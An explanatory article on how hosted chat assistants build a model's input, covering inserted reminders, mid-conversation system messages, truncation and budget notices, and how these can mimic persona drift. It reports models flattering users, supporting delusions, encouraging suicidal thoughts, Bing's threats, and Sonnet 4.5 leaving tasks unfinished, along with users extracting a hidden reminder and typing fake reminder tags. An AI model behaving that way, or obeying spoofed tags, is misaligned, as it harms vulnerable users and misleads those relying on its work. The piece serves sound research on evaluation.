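# Inserted reminders, truncation and context compaction in hosted AI assistants

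## What the model reads and what the user sees

A hosted assistant is a chat product that a company runs on its own servers, such as Anthropic's Claude.ai or OpenAI's ChatGPT. It combines a large language model with a harness. The model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. The harness is the software that builds the model's input, calls the model and handles its output. The transcript is the conversation the user sees on the screen or in an exported file. The model input is the full text the model reads before it writes a given reply, and it can differ considerably from the transcript.

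What the model reads differs from what the user sees mostly for mundane reasons. Long conversations cost money to process, and every model has a maximum input size. But the difference matters to anyone who uses long chats to study how a model behaves, because a change in the replies may come from the model or from the software that prepares its input.

### One turn, step by step

A language model keeps no memory from one reply to the next. Its weights, the numbers produced by training, stay the same while people chat with it, so whatever it needs to know about the conversation has to be in the text it receives. Anthropic tells developers in its guide *Using the Messages API* to send the full history with each request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which a developer's program sends text to a model and gets text back.) OpenAI likewise describes each request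 to its models as "independent and stateless".

In an example from Anthropic's guide, a program sends the greeting "Hello, Claude" and the model answers "Hello!" The greeting comes to 12 tokens, including some formatting around the words. A token is the unit of text a model processes, about three quarters of an English word. To request a description of large language models next, the program must send the greeting, the answer and the new question together, 30 tokens in all, and the model reads the whole exchange from the start.

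The input grows with every turn. If each exchange adds about k tokens, the model reads roughly nk tokens to write its nth reply, and n(n + 1)k/2 tokens over the whole conversation. At 500 tokens per exchange, it reads about 20,000 tokens to write the fortieth reply and about 410,000 over all forty. Both companies also offer to store the history on their servers, so a developer sends only the new message. The model still needs the earlier text, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in a chain of responses as input.

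When a user sends the eleventh message of a conversation in a chat app, the harness assembles the model input. It begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider that comes before the conversation. Anthropic publishes one version of the core system prompt for its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, some chats with web search off use that version, and other chats use unpublished versions. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked the model Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt no longer mentions. The answer listed further blocks of instructions on memory, past chats, web search and other features, which the harness adds according to what the user has switched on. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence on its own, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic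 states about unpublished versions.

Before the user's first message, the harness may also insert notes the assistant saved in earlier conversations. Anthropic's lesson for ordinary users, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, warns them that they are "not the only author" of the model's input.

The earlier messages come next, each labeled with a role. The system role marks instructions from the provider or developer, the user role marks what the person typed, and the assistant role marks the model's replies. OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a reference page for developers, gives system instructions precedence over user instructions. A role label does not prove who wrote a message, however. OpenAI's models treat assistant messages as their own earlier output, while Anthropic lets developers write assistant messages themselves. A model has no separate record of its replies,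 so if a harness shortened or rewrote one, the model would have only the altered version.

The harness puts the new message after the old ones and may add text of its own. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's system prompt for that model in the app as of 9 November, mentions a reminder for long conversations that the company appends to the user's message. The model then writes its reply. The harness formats the reply, may filter it, displays it and adds it to the transcript. It repeats the whole process for the twelfth message.

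All of this has to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once. The reply counts towards the limit too, as do some models' reasoning tokens, the text they generate to plan an answer. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of one million tokens for chats with the newest Claude models and 200,000 (about 500 pages) for older ones. Few people type that much, but files, search results and tool output also count. In the early years of chat products, a user who hit the limit had to start a new conversation. Now the harness usually makes room by shortening what the model reads, and Anthropic keeps the full chat history even after Claude has summarised the earlier parts.

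### Notation

A few symbols make it easier to say where a change came from. Let H be the transcript up to and including the user's newest message. Let z be the hidden state of the product, meaning everything on the company's side that can affect the reply and that the transcript does not show. Let A be the assembly step, in which the harness turns H and z into the model input X. The model M then produces the reply Y:

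X = A(H, z), and Y is drawn from M given X.

The model draws its reply by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens and sampling from them, so the same X can yield different replies. The form follows *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which expresses a model's context as the output of an assembly function applied to several components.

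Companies that run chat products rarely publish A in full, but open descriptions of similar software give a good idea of it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent in which one component takes the user's query, another picks the material to go with it, and a third cuts the result down to a token budget before the model reads it. A can also treat the same text differently from one turn to the next. Anthropic has a test feature that lets a developer insert a system message that the model reads for the current turn only. The message stays in the stored history, but A leaves it out of the next model input.

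As for z, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists the layers between a user and a reply, including the account's subscription tier, the experimental group the company has assigned it to, feature flags, memory, hidden instructions and the provider's choice of sampling settings. Some of these shape X, while others affect the reply more directly, because z also determines which model M is and what settings it runs with.

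### The app and the API

A researcher using the app sees H and Y but not A, z or X. The researcher may not even be sure of M, since Anthropic sends some requests for its Fable models to Claude Opus 5 instead. With the API, the researcher writes most of X directly, which is the harness's job in the app.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Transcript | Visible | The researcher supplies it |
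| z | Hidden state of the product | Hidden | Much smaller, though the provider still controls the servers |
| A | Assembly step | Hidden | Mostly the researcher's own code |
| X | Model input | Hidden | Mostly known |
| M | Model that answers | The app shows a name, which may not settle the matter | The request names it, but the version behind the name may change |
| Y | Reply | Visible | Visible |

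Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the app and the closest matching API model. They used nine benchmarks, with a new chat for every question and memory turned off. On average, the apps scored 3.4 percentage points lower, and their answers varied more from run to run. Some gaps were far larger. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking got 94% right through the API and 75% in the app. On a test of sycophancy, or siding with the user, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6 through the API and 44.2 in the app, where a higher score means less sycophancy. The app did better in a minority of comparisons.

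The team then tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour through the API. For five of the systems, they added publicly circulating copies of the system prompts to the start of the API queries. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the apps', but the average absolute accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the sampling and reasoning settings did not account for the gap either. Wang and colleagues can't tell which hidden layer is responsible or confirm that an app and its matching API name serve the same version of a model. Still, their result suggests that copying an app's system prompt may not be enough to reproduce its behaviour. The result comes from single questions, so the harness had no long conversation to shorten.

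A model's behaviour in conversation can also differ between the app and the API, and not always in the same direction. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half in the app and half through API models that OpenAI provides for evaluating the app's behaviour. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and research assistants graded every reply. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in the app, while ChatGPT-5 did somewhat worse in the app. Each combination of model and access route had only 14 conversations, and the graders agreed only moderately, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The reversal between the two models is harder to dismiss, and it means that no simple correction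 can convert API results to app results.

Using the API does not by itself keep M constant either. Kirgis and colleagues ran the same 14 opening prompts on ChatGPT-5 through the API in August and October 2025, using the name gpt-5-chat-latest both times. In August, bad behaviours outnumbered good ones about ten to one, and in October good ones outnumbered bad ones by a similar margin. A name that includes a release date is safer for an experiment that has to be repeatable.

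### Persona drift

AI companies train their models towards a default character, usually a helpful and rather reserved assistant. Persona drift is a change in the character or manner a model shows over a conversation.

Some definitions of drift assume more than others. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines it as a progressive divergence from an assigned role, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) as a gradual move away from the personality the provider specified. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use the term for models that slip into harmful or bizarre behaviour, which they predict from measurements of the model's internal activity. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, assume the least. They count any change in the observable register of the replies, relative to matched reference contexts, without supposing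 that the model has a lasting self. Their definition is the most usable for hosted chats, because outsiders can't inspect the model's internals there. It also leaves open whether drift is gradual. In the long coding sessions they studied, drift could already be present at the earliest point they measured.

The weights don't change during a chat, so drift in this sense is a change in how one fixed M responds as ordinary conversation makes X longer. One proposed mechanism is that the system prompt loses influence as more text follows it. In 2024, Li and colleagues reported significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself.

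People study drift in long chats partly because short tests miss it, and partly because some of the worst outcomes have come after long use. In the summer of 2025, journalists documented users whose delusions had deepened over long conversations with chatbots, and lawsuits followed. Lu and colleagues reproduced something similar with a simulated user in emotional distress. Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from its default character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Coding and how-to questions kept the models they tested close to the default. A more everyday worry is whether an assistant still follows its initial instructions at the end of a long working session.

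### Four interventions

In a hosted chat long enough to show drift, the harness also has more opportunities to make changes that don't appear on the user's screen. It can add text, such as a reminder, for the model to read alongside the user's words. It can drop earlier messages from the model input without replacing them (truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction). It can also send the request to a different model from the one the user selected (routing). The first three change the model input, X, and routing changes the model, M. Any of the four can change the replies while the on-screen transcript continues without a visible break, so the change can be mistaken for drift.

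## Text the provider adds during a conversation

A harness can change a model's behavior partway through a chat by adding text that the user didn't write. Anthropic does this in Claude.ai and publishes some of the instructions that prepare its models for the added text.

### Reminders in Claude.ai

Near the end of the system prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the original one for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison dates to 15 October 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". It said it might add a set of reminders to the end of the person's message, inside a tag called long_conversation_reminder. (A tag is a label that marks where a piece of text begins and ends.) Claude was to act on the reminders if they were relevant and otherwise continue normally.

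The prompt for Claude Opus 5 dated 9 November 2026 has a longer section on reminders, which lists six: long_conversation_reminder, ethics_reminder, image_reminder, ip_reminder, system_warning and cyber_warning. Anthropic may send one when "a classifier fires or another condition is met". A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, and a harness can use one to flag a message that looks like a request for malware, for example. A single message could therefore set off a reminder early in a chat. The long-conversation reminder still goes at the end of the person's message. Its stated purpose is to help Claude keep its instructions, and the section no longer includes the blunter remark about forgetting.

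In the section, Anthropic doesn't give the wording of any of the six reminders. It also doesn't say how long a chat must be before the long-conversation reminder appears, how often that reminder repeats, or whether a copy added to one message stays in the model input on later turns.

The six names are older than Opus 5. An unofficial summary of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, *claude opus 4 6*, lists the same ones. It also gives the site's own explanation of each, such as describing system_warning as a response to attempted manipulation. A commentator's comparison of successive prompts, *evolution of claude system prompts*, lists the reminders section among the parts that Anthropic has not changed since introducing them. Between 30 October and 9 November 2026, Anthropic added a passage to the Opus 5 prompt about helping people decide how to vote, but did not change the reminders section.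 Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), also dated 9 November, has the same six reminders, with only small differences in wording.

Both prompts also address fake reminders. A user can type a tag at the end of a message and claim that it comes from Anthropic. The model can't verify the source, because a real reminder and a good imitation are the same tokens in the same place. Anthropic has therefore committed never to send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions or asks it to act against its values. Claude should be wary of tagged text in a user's turn, especially when that text conflicts with those values.

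This commitment helps explain late changes in a chat. If Anthropic keeps to it, reminders can make Claude stricter, cooler or more careful, but they can't directly make it more permissive, so they are an unlikely cause when it becomes looser late in a conversation. However, if a reminder appears for a few turns and then stops, the return to normal may look like loosening.

### The wording users extracted

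Users have got Claude to reproduce what appears to be the full text of the long-conversation reminder, and have posted it online. This version is unofficial and undated, and Anthropic may have changed the reminder since. The posted text is a little over 500 words long and contains eight passages, four of which also appear in the prompts Anthropic published for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

| Passage in the extracted reminder | In the published Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 prompts? |
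|---|---|
| Don't encourage or support self-destructive behaviour | Yes, with one more sentence |
| Don't open a reply by praising the question or idea | No |
| Don't use emojis unless the person does or asks for them | Yes |
| Don't write actions between asterisks unless asked | Yes |
| Evaluate theories and claims critically, and point out their flaws | No |
| Watch for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality, and raise concerns openly | Yes |
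| Give honest feedback even if it is unwelcome | No |
| Keep track of what is roleplay, and break character if the person's wellbeing requires it | No |

The wellbeing passages match almost word for word. Repeating them late in a chat fits the stated purpose, since the model had them at the start and may be giving them less weight. The other four passages, about three fifths of the text, are new instructions for a model that began with the published prompt. After forty turns of encouraging a user, such a model would be told for the first time to look for flaws. The reminder would add nothing new, however, for a model whose prompt already contained all eight passages. Anthropic may have written it for an older model with such a prompt, and the prompt versions it doesn't publish may contain the passages too.

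The extracted text is probably close to what Anthropic was sending at the time. Its overlap with the published prompts is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model asked for its hidden reminder could produce a plausible one by copying from its own system prompt. The four passages with no counterpart in those prompts are better evidence, because the model would have had to get them from somewhere else. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes three of the four and describes users reading them in the reasoning that Claude displays before it answers.

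The reminder is about 700 tokens long, so if the user types a twenty-word message, the reminder makes up about 96% of the words in the user's turn. It also comes at the end of that turn, directly before the model's reply. According to one account of persona drift, a system prompt loses influence because more text keeps accumulating after it. If so, an instruction should have the most effect at the end of the newest message.

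### What users complained about

Fitzgerald, citing user reports, describes a pattern in which a productive conversation goes on for some time, the reminder appears in Claude's visible reasoning, and Claude becomes critical and distant. The user realises that the model has instructions to look for symptoms of mental illness. The conversation then turns to the reminder itself, and the user gives up or switches to a competitor. One unnamed user said every long chat had "turned into a meta discussion about how annoying the long conversation reminders are". Fitzgerald also reports that the reminder appeared several times while he was working on the article with Claude, once straight after they had discussed the harm it does.

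The article is weak evidence of how often this happened. It is an opinion piece that calls the reminder dehumanising, quotes one person, and gives no count of affected chats and no comparison with similar chats that had no reminder. People who noticed nothing had no reason to write in. But the users' descriptions roughly match the instructions in the extracted text. A model that stops opening with praise, looks for flaws in every theory and raises concerns about psychosis will seem colder than it did earlier in the chat, and some users will conclude that it thinks they are ill.

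Anthropic has a reasonable motive for such a text. A late instruction to stop flattering and start questioning is aimed at the long chats that deepen users' delusions. But length alone doesn't distinguish those chats from long chats about a dissertation. In its 2025 prompts, Anthropic let the model decide whether the reminder was relevant, and the complaints suggest that the model sometimes decided wrongly.

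The later prompts include instructions relevant to two of the complaints. In the November 2026 prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, Anthropic tells Claude not to treat reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality. In the Opus 5 prompt, it also tells Claude to raise concerns about someone's mental health kindly and to avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation". Neither instruction is in the published 2025 prompts for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic doesn't give its reasons for them, so it's unclear whether the complaints played a part.

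Fitzgerald mainly wants Anthropic to build safety measures into training or keep them in the backend, where users can't see them. One can sympathise with users who have just read instructions telling Claude to check them for psychosis. But they knew why Claude had changed only because they could see the reminder. If it had been hidden, they would have seen a friendly assistant turn cold around the fortieth message, and would probably have concluded that long conversations make Claude cold.

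### System messages partway through a conversation

Developers who build on Claude through the API have a different way to add instructions during a conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes how to place a message with the system role among the user and assistant messages. The instruction applies from that point on. The feature arrived with Claude Opus 4.8, and Willison considered it one of the release's more interesting changes.

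The API restricts where a system message can appear and rejects any request that breaks these rules. A system message that contains text must come directly after a user message, or after an assistant turn that ends with the result of a tool run on Anthropic's servers. It must also be either the last message or directly before an assistant reply. It can't open the conversation, because instructions for the whole conversation belong in the ordinary system prompt, and it can't come between the model's request to use a tool and the tool's result.

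A developer could instead edit the system prompt at the top, but this can cost more. To reduce the expense of processing long inputs, the API can store work it has already done and reuse it, which Anthropic calls prompt caching. The API checks the tools first, then the system prompt, then the messages, and it can reuse stored work only up to the point where the new input stops matching a recent one byte for byte. If a developer adds a sentence to the system prompt, the API has to process everything after it again, whereas adding the sentence at the end keeps the stored work for the earlier text usable.

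According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, input to Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million tokens, or $0.25 if the API can read it from the cache. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, editing the system prompt means paying full price for all of it again, about a dollar, before any charge for storing the new version. Adding the instruction at the end costs about two and a half cents plus the price of the instruction. Editing is therefore about forty times as expensive, or about ten times on most other Claude models. This gives companies that run long conversations a strong reason to put new instructions near the end, where they are also likely to have the most effect on the next reply.

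Under Anthropic's order of precedence, a later system message overrides an earlier one when they conflict, and a system message sent mid-conversation overrides the system prompt for the turns that follow. Both take precedence over the user's instructions. Anthropic's list of uses for mid-conversation system messages includes "policy or persona changes". A developer can therefore give an assistant a new persona at turn thirty, and someone who has only the transcript will see the change without the instruction that caused it.

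A developer can also use a system message to give the model a new tool or withdraw an old one. In a test feature, a system message with no text can change the effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into its replies. If such a message makes replies shallower, even a full record of the words the model read would not contain the cause. In the notation used earlier, the hidden state z affects the reply Y without going through the text of X.

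A model may also ignore or resist a system message. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even in system messages. It advises developers to state facts, such as how much of the token budget is left, because telling Claude to ignore the user works less well. Anthropic also trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to distrust instructions hidden in tool results, which attackers sometimes plant there. As a side effect, both models may disregard a system message that directly follows a tool result. A reminder in the same position can therefore work on one Claude model and fail on another, so it might stop working if a harness switches models during a conversation.

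### Messages that last one turn

By default, a mid-conversation system message stays in the model input permanently, which is awkward for repeated reminders because the copies accumulate. If a harness adds a 700-token reminder to each of the last twenty messages of a forty-turn chat and every copy stays, the input at turn forty contains 14,000 tokens of reminders and about 20,000 tokens of conversation, assuming 500 tokens per exchange.

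The one-turn system messages described earlier solve this. Anthropic calls them turn-scoped and put them into beta on 1 September 2026. The developer marks a message to clear when the next user message arrives, and from then on the API doesn't charge for it. The message stays in place through assistant replies but clears at any user message, even one that contains only tool results, so an agent that calls ten tools in a row needs a new copy after each result.

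In Anthropic's example, a developer asks for a short status update and adds a turn-scoped note that the reader is on call and the reply should stay under fifty words. The model writes a short reply, and on the next turn the note is gone and replies can be any length again. The transcript then has one oddly brief reply among many, and nothing the user wrote explains it.

The developer has to keep the expired message in place, word for word, because on the newer Claude models the API checks that nothing before a stored piece of the model's reasoning has changed. Deleting an old reminder or updating the time in it would make that check fail. The stored history therefore keeps every reminder, which helps anyone who investigates the conversation later.

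The expiry of reminders can also mislead an investigator who adds a new question to the end of a stored forty-turn conversation and sends it to the API to see how the model behaves. The model's input would then contain none of the expired reminders, including the ones that shaped its earlier replies. It would contain a fifty-word answer, for example, without the reminder that set that length, and the model might keep its next answer short to match. To find out what caused the reply at turn twelve, the investigator has to cut the history off just before that reply, so that the reminder for that turn is still active.

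### Whose words the model takes them for

The same text may affect the model differently in a system message than in a reminder attached to the user's message, because the two roles have different authority. According to the developer guide, Claude follows instructions in a user's turn but treats them as having the user's authority.

Claude.ai's long-conversation reminder is attached to the user's message. Claude relies on the section on reminders in the system prompt, thousands of words earlier, to know that the last 500 words of a message may not be the user's. This is slightly circular, because Anthropic sends the reminder since Claude may lose track of its instructions in a long chat, and the explanation of the reminder is one of those instructions.

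If the explanation does become less effective, the model will read the reminder as the user's own words. It might then answer a question about a poem by agreeing to be less flattering, or assume the user brought up psychosis. This could partly explain why, by Fitzgerald's account, so many conversations turned into discussions of the reminder. That is only a guess, since a user who can see the reminder in Claude's reasoning is quite likely to bring it up anyway.

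For Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic tells developers to put the user's words in the user's message and any reminder in a separate system message after it, never in the same block of text. With most other models that accept these system messages, if a person types something while Claude is busy with a task, the developer can pass it on inside a system message that begins by explaining that the user sent it. A record of the model input would then show the user's words under the system role.

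### Token-budget notices

Some added text states how much room the model has left. Anthropic lists a falling token budget among the facts a developer might report in a system message. Claude.ai seems to use something similar. An unofficial comparison of two of its prompts, *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, shows a tag near the top that sets a token budget of 190,000, just under the 200,000-token window Anthropic lists for older Claude models in the app.

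When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its developer documentation described a budget tag at the start of the conversation and an update after each tool call with the tokens used and remaining. The updates came in a tag called system_warning, which is also the name of one of the six Claude.ai reminders. The two may be unrelated, which is a good reason not to guess a reminder's purpose from its name.

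Such notices may affect behaviour. Engineers at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported in 2025 that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished when it seemed to judge, often wrongly, that its context window was nearly full. The hurried behaviour went away when they gave the model access to a million-token window but still used no more than 200,000 tokens. They ran no controlled experiment, but the fix mainly changed how much space seemed to remain and left the amount of text the model had to handle roughly the same.

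The effects of token budget notices are easy to confuse with persona drift because the number in the notices changes as the chat goes on. A fixed reminder should change the model's behaviour abruptly at the turn where it first appears, but a count of remaining tokens can change it gradually, with replies becoming a little more hurried each time, as many people expect persona drift to do.

### Experiments on repeated reminders

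Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested reminders under controlled conditions. They had several open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) play the part of a user over many turns, both in a made-up task of repeated rewriting and in simulated customer-service conversations. At each turn they compared the model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of a reference model that had kept to the original goal. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the possible next tokens x, it is

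D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they come apart.

The divergence did not keep growing. It settled around a stable level with some random variation, and simple reminders of the goal lowered it. Dongre and colleagues explain this as a process with a restoring force, in which something pulls the model back as it moves away. A minimal equation of that type is enough to show what reminders should do:

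D(t+1) = D(t) + k[D* − D(t)] − δ(t) + noise.

Here D* is the level at which the divergence settles without reminders, k is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the process returns to that level, and δ(t) is the effect of a reminder at turn t, or zero if there is none. A single reminder lowers the divergence by δ, and δ(1 − k)^m of that reduction remains after m more turns. With k = 0.3, about a sixth is left after five turns. Reminders at every turn hold the divergence at D* − δ/k. With the same k, this reduction is more than three times as large as the one from a single reminder. If long chats behave like this, the harness has to keep repeating the reminder for a lasting effect, and the behaviour will gradually drift back once the reminders stop.

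In another experiment, repeating instructions helped only partly. Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated more than 200,000 conversations and found that performance fell by 39% on average when the user gave the instructions for a task bit by bit instead of all at once. In one variant, run on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the simulated user repeated all the earlier instructions in every new message. Both models did better, but neither did as well as when it received everything at the start. In these tests the models had often settled on a wrong answer early, and repeating the instructions did not fully undo that.

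Neither experiment used Anthropic's reminder or a hosted app. In *Drift No More?* the models played users, and the reminders restated a goal that the model already had. The text extracted from Claude.ai also includes instructions for behaviour that the published 2025 prompts don't mention. Such a reminder could move a model away from how it behaved at the start of the chat, even when it works as intended. Anyone who measured drift as distance from the opening turns would count that change as more drift.

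### Notices shown only to the user

The word "reminder" also covers messages meant for the user. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would prompt people to take a break during long sessions. Some laws now require regular notices from companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. Under California's law, which took effect in January 2026, an operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not a person and that they should take a break.

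A notice that the app shows on screen but doesn't include in the model's input can affect the next reply only by changing what the person types. Someone who has just read that they've been chatting for three hours may say goodbye or ask the assistant whether they should stop, and the model will respond to that. An exported chat may leave out the notice, in which case an investigator would see the person's message but not what prompted it.

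A company could also comply with the same law by having the model deliver the notice itself, which, unlike the first method, would change what the model reads. The harness would need to add an instruction to the model input, and the model's reply, including the notice, would become part of the history that the model reads on every later turn. A companion playing a ship's captain in a story may be less able to resume the captain's voice after telling the user it is software.

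## Earlier messages dropped without notice

A harness can also truncate the conversation, dropping earlier messages from the model input while the user's screen still shows them. Because long conversations are expensive to process, a product may do this well before the context window is full.

### How a sliding window works

The usual method is a sliding window, which keeps the most recent part of the conversation. The harness has a budget, B, for the number of tokens of history it will send. B may be whatever the context window has left after the system prompt, the tool descriptions and some space for the reply, or a smaller figure that the company chose to save money. Before each reply, the harness takes these steps:

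1. Count the tokens in every message, including the new one.
2. If the total is no more than B, send everything.
3. Otherwise, remove the oldest exchange and count again, until the rest fits.

The model receives the longest unbroken run of messages, ending with the newest, whose total length is within the length limit B.

Few companies publish how many tokens of conversation history they send to the model, but Percy Chat, a small app that offers a choice of models, does. Rufrano explains in *Message length and context limits* that the free plan sends about 12,000 tokens and drops the oldest messages beyond that. The two paid plans send about 60,000 and 120,000.

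Suppose a user with a 12,000-token budget writes messages of 150 tokens and gets replies of 450. After twenty exchanges, the history is exactly 12,000 tokens. The 21st message brings it to 12,150, so the harness removes the first exchange and sends the remaining 11,550 tokens. It removes one more exchange with every message after that. At the 40th message, the model receives only exchanges 21 to 39 and the new message. In general, for a budget of B tokens, user messages of u tokens and replies of r tokens, the harness removes the first exchange at message n, where n is the smallest integer for which (n − 1)(u + r) + u > B.

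Suppose the user wrote "don't send any emails until I tell you to" in the first message and never repeated it. From the 21st message on, the model receives neither the instruction nor any sign that it existed. The user can still scroll up and find it, and will probably conclude that the model is ignoring it.

An instruction about style may lose its effect more slowly. If the first message asked for replies without bullet points, the model still has nineteen such replies in its input at the 21st message, and models tend to continue in the style of the text before them. The last reply written while the instruction was still in the input drops out at the 40th message. In between, the replies may gradually return to the model's usual style, which would look very much like persona drift.

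Which messages are dropped depends on small details of the code, such as whether the harness removes single messages or whole exchanges. A harness that removes single messages would need to drop only the user's first message at turn 21, which leaves exactly 12,000 tokens. The conversation would then start with the model's answer to a question it can no longer see.

Prompt caching gives developers a reason to cut more history than they need to, because removing messages every turn changes the start of the history and invalidates the cache each time. *Developer notes on the Realtime API* (Bakkum, 2025) describes a setting for OpenAI's voice service that removes 20% of the window at once, so that the start changes less often. In the worked example, a harness with that rule would cut the history to at most 9,600 tokens, removing five exchanges at the 21st message and nothing more until the 26th.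 The user would notice nothing for several turns and then find that the model had lost five exchanges at once.

Rufrano tells Percy Chat's users that "trimming is invisible in the chat" and is usually why a model seems to forget something from much earlier. The app has a meter that compares the conversation's length with the model's full window. In his example it reads 18K / 200K, well within the green zone. But a free user's model would receive only about 12,000 of those tokens, so about a third of the conversation would already be missing.

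### Refusing, ending the chat or dropping messages

When a conversation has become too long, an API can refuse the request and return an error instead of silently trimming the conversation. The Claude API has done this since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, a developer guide from 2025. Anthropic contrasts the error with "silently truncating the context", which implies that the API used to do that. In the 2026 version of the guide, *Context windows*, the main strategy for long conversations is compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary.

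By default, OpenAI's Responses API rejects an input that is too long. If the developer sets truncation to "auto", the API instead drops items from the beginning of the conversation, according to *Module*, OpenAI's reference page for Ruby programmers. When a conversation is too long, the Realtime API, which handles voice conversations, drops the oldest messages without summarising them unless the developer turns truncation off.

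According to Bakkum, the voice model gpt-realtime has a window of 32,768 tokens as of September 2025. A reply can take up to 4,096 of them, which leaves 28,672 for input. Instructions and tools can take up to 16,384 of those, so a developer who uses the full allowance has 12,288 left for the conversation. The service also drops some audio once it has a transcript, so the model may keep a speaker's words but lose the tone of voice.

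An API may not truncate as its documentation describes. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer using GPT-5.2 found that the "auto" truncation setting shortened inputs far below the model's limit. Another user reproduced the problem. The API cut a single message of 136,406 tokens to 72,002, although one participant said GPT-5 models accept up to 272,000 input tokens. When the same text was split into two messages of about 68,000 tokens each, the API kept all of it. "Auto" apparently had an undocumented limit on the length of each message. A pasted book or a large log file could lose nearly half its text this way.

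An app can also end the chat and make the user start a new one. Microsoft did this with its Bing chatbot in February 2023, after users published long conversations in which it insulted people, made threats and, in one case, declared its love for a *New York Times* journalist. Microsoft said some of this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model. It limited each chat to five turns and each user to fifty turns a day, then relaxed both limits over the following days and months. It introduced the cap because of the chatbot's behaviour, not because conversations had outgrown the context window. The cap also prevented outsiders from investigating that behaviour, because they could no longer hold conversations long enough to produce it.

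| Service | What the provider documents for a conversation that is too long |
|---|---|
| Claude API | An error, in the 2025 guide; compaction as the main strategy, in the 2026 guide |
| Claude app | A summary of the earlier messages |
| OpenAI Responses API | An error by default; "auto" drops the oldest items |
| OpenAI Realtime API | Drops the oldest messages by default; an error if the developer turns truncation off |
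| ChatGPT | Window sizes by plan, without an explanation of what happens to older messages |
| Gemini app | Window sizes by plan, with a warning that replies may miss some content |

A company's API documentation doesn't establish how its app handles long conversations. If the API rejects requests that are too long, the app still has to shorten the conversation or end it.

### Limits in ChatGPT and Gemini

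ChatGPT's context window depends on the user's plan and the type of model, and OpenAI has published conflicting sizes for it. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a total window of 27,000 tokens for free users of the fast "Instant" model, while a help page from the same month, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, listed 16,000. By the end of October, OpenAI had replaced that help page with *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, which lists no window sizes.

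The most recent figures for paid plans come from a third party, AI Toolbox, whose *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's plan table as of 9 September. AI Toolbox makes a browser extension that shows how full the context window is, so it has a commercial interest in people worrying about context limits. But its figure for free users matches the one OpenAI published in June, and its figures for reasoning models match those on OpenAI's June help page.

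| Plan | Instant models, OpenAI help page, June 2026 | Instant models, plan table in September 2026, from AI Toolbox | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 16,000 | 27,000 | Varies |
| Go | Not listed | 54,000 | 256,000 |
| Plus, Business | 32,000 | 54,000 | 256,000 |
| Pro | 128,000 | 128,000 | 400,000 |
| Enterprise | 128,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |

Only part of each context window is available for the conversation, and OpenAI estimates that free users have room for about 12 pages of input. At 400 tokens a page, the rate Anthropic uses for its own windows, that is 4,800 tokens, less than a fifth of the full window. If earlier turns must fit in that space, a free user whose exchanges are 600 tokens each would lose the first one at the ninth message. OpenAI says its page counts are approximate and change with the features in use, so the same chat might lose its first message at different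 points on different days.

AI Toolbox says that when a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the context window, ChatGPT usually stops sending the earliest messages to the model without warning the user. Sometimes it instead ends the chat with a notice that the conversation has reached its maximum length. This is plausible because OpenAI offers developers much the same choice, but OpenAI doesn't confirm it on the pages where it lists context window sizes.

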